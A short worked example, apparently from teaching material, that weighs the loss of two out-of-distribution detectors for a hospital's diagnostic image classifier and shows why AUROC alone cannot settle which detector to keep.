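With outlier training, the detector catches five more cases of unlisted diseases, which reduces the total loss by 5. It also flags 90 more cases of known diseases. Each of those flags has a loss of 0.5, compared with an average of 0.2 when the classifier diagnoses the patient, so the 90 flags add 27. Overall, the loss rises by 22, so the hospital should keep the original detector.

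If the classifier were right on only 40% of the photographs from the new camera, each diagnosis would incur an average loss of 0.6, more than the loss from a flag. The same 90 flags would then reduce the loss by 9, and outlier training would reduce the total loss by 14. The AUROC on unlisted diseases would be identical in both cases, so the hospital would need diagnosed photographs from the new camera to choose between the detectors.
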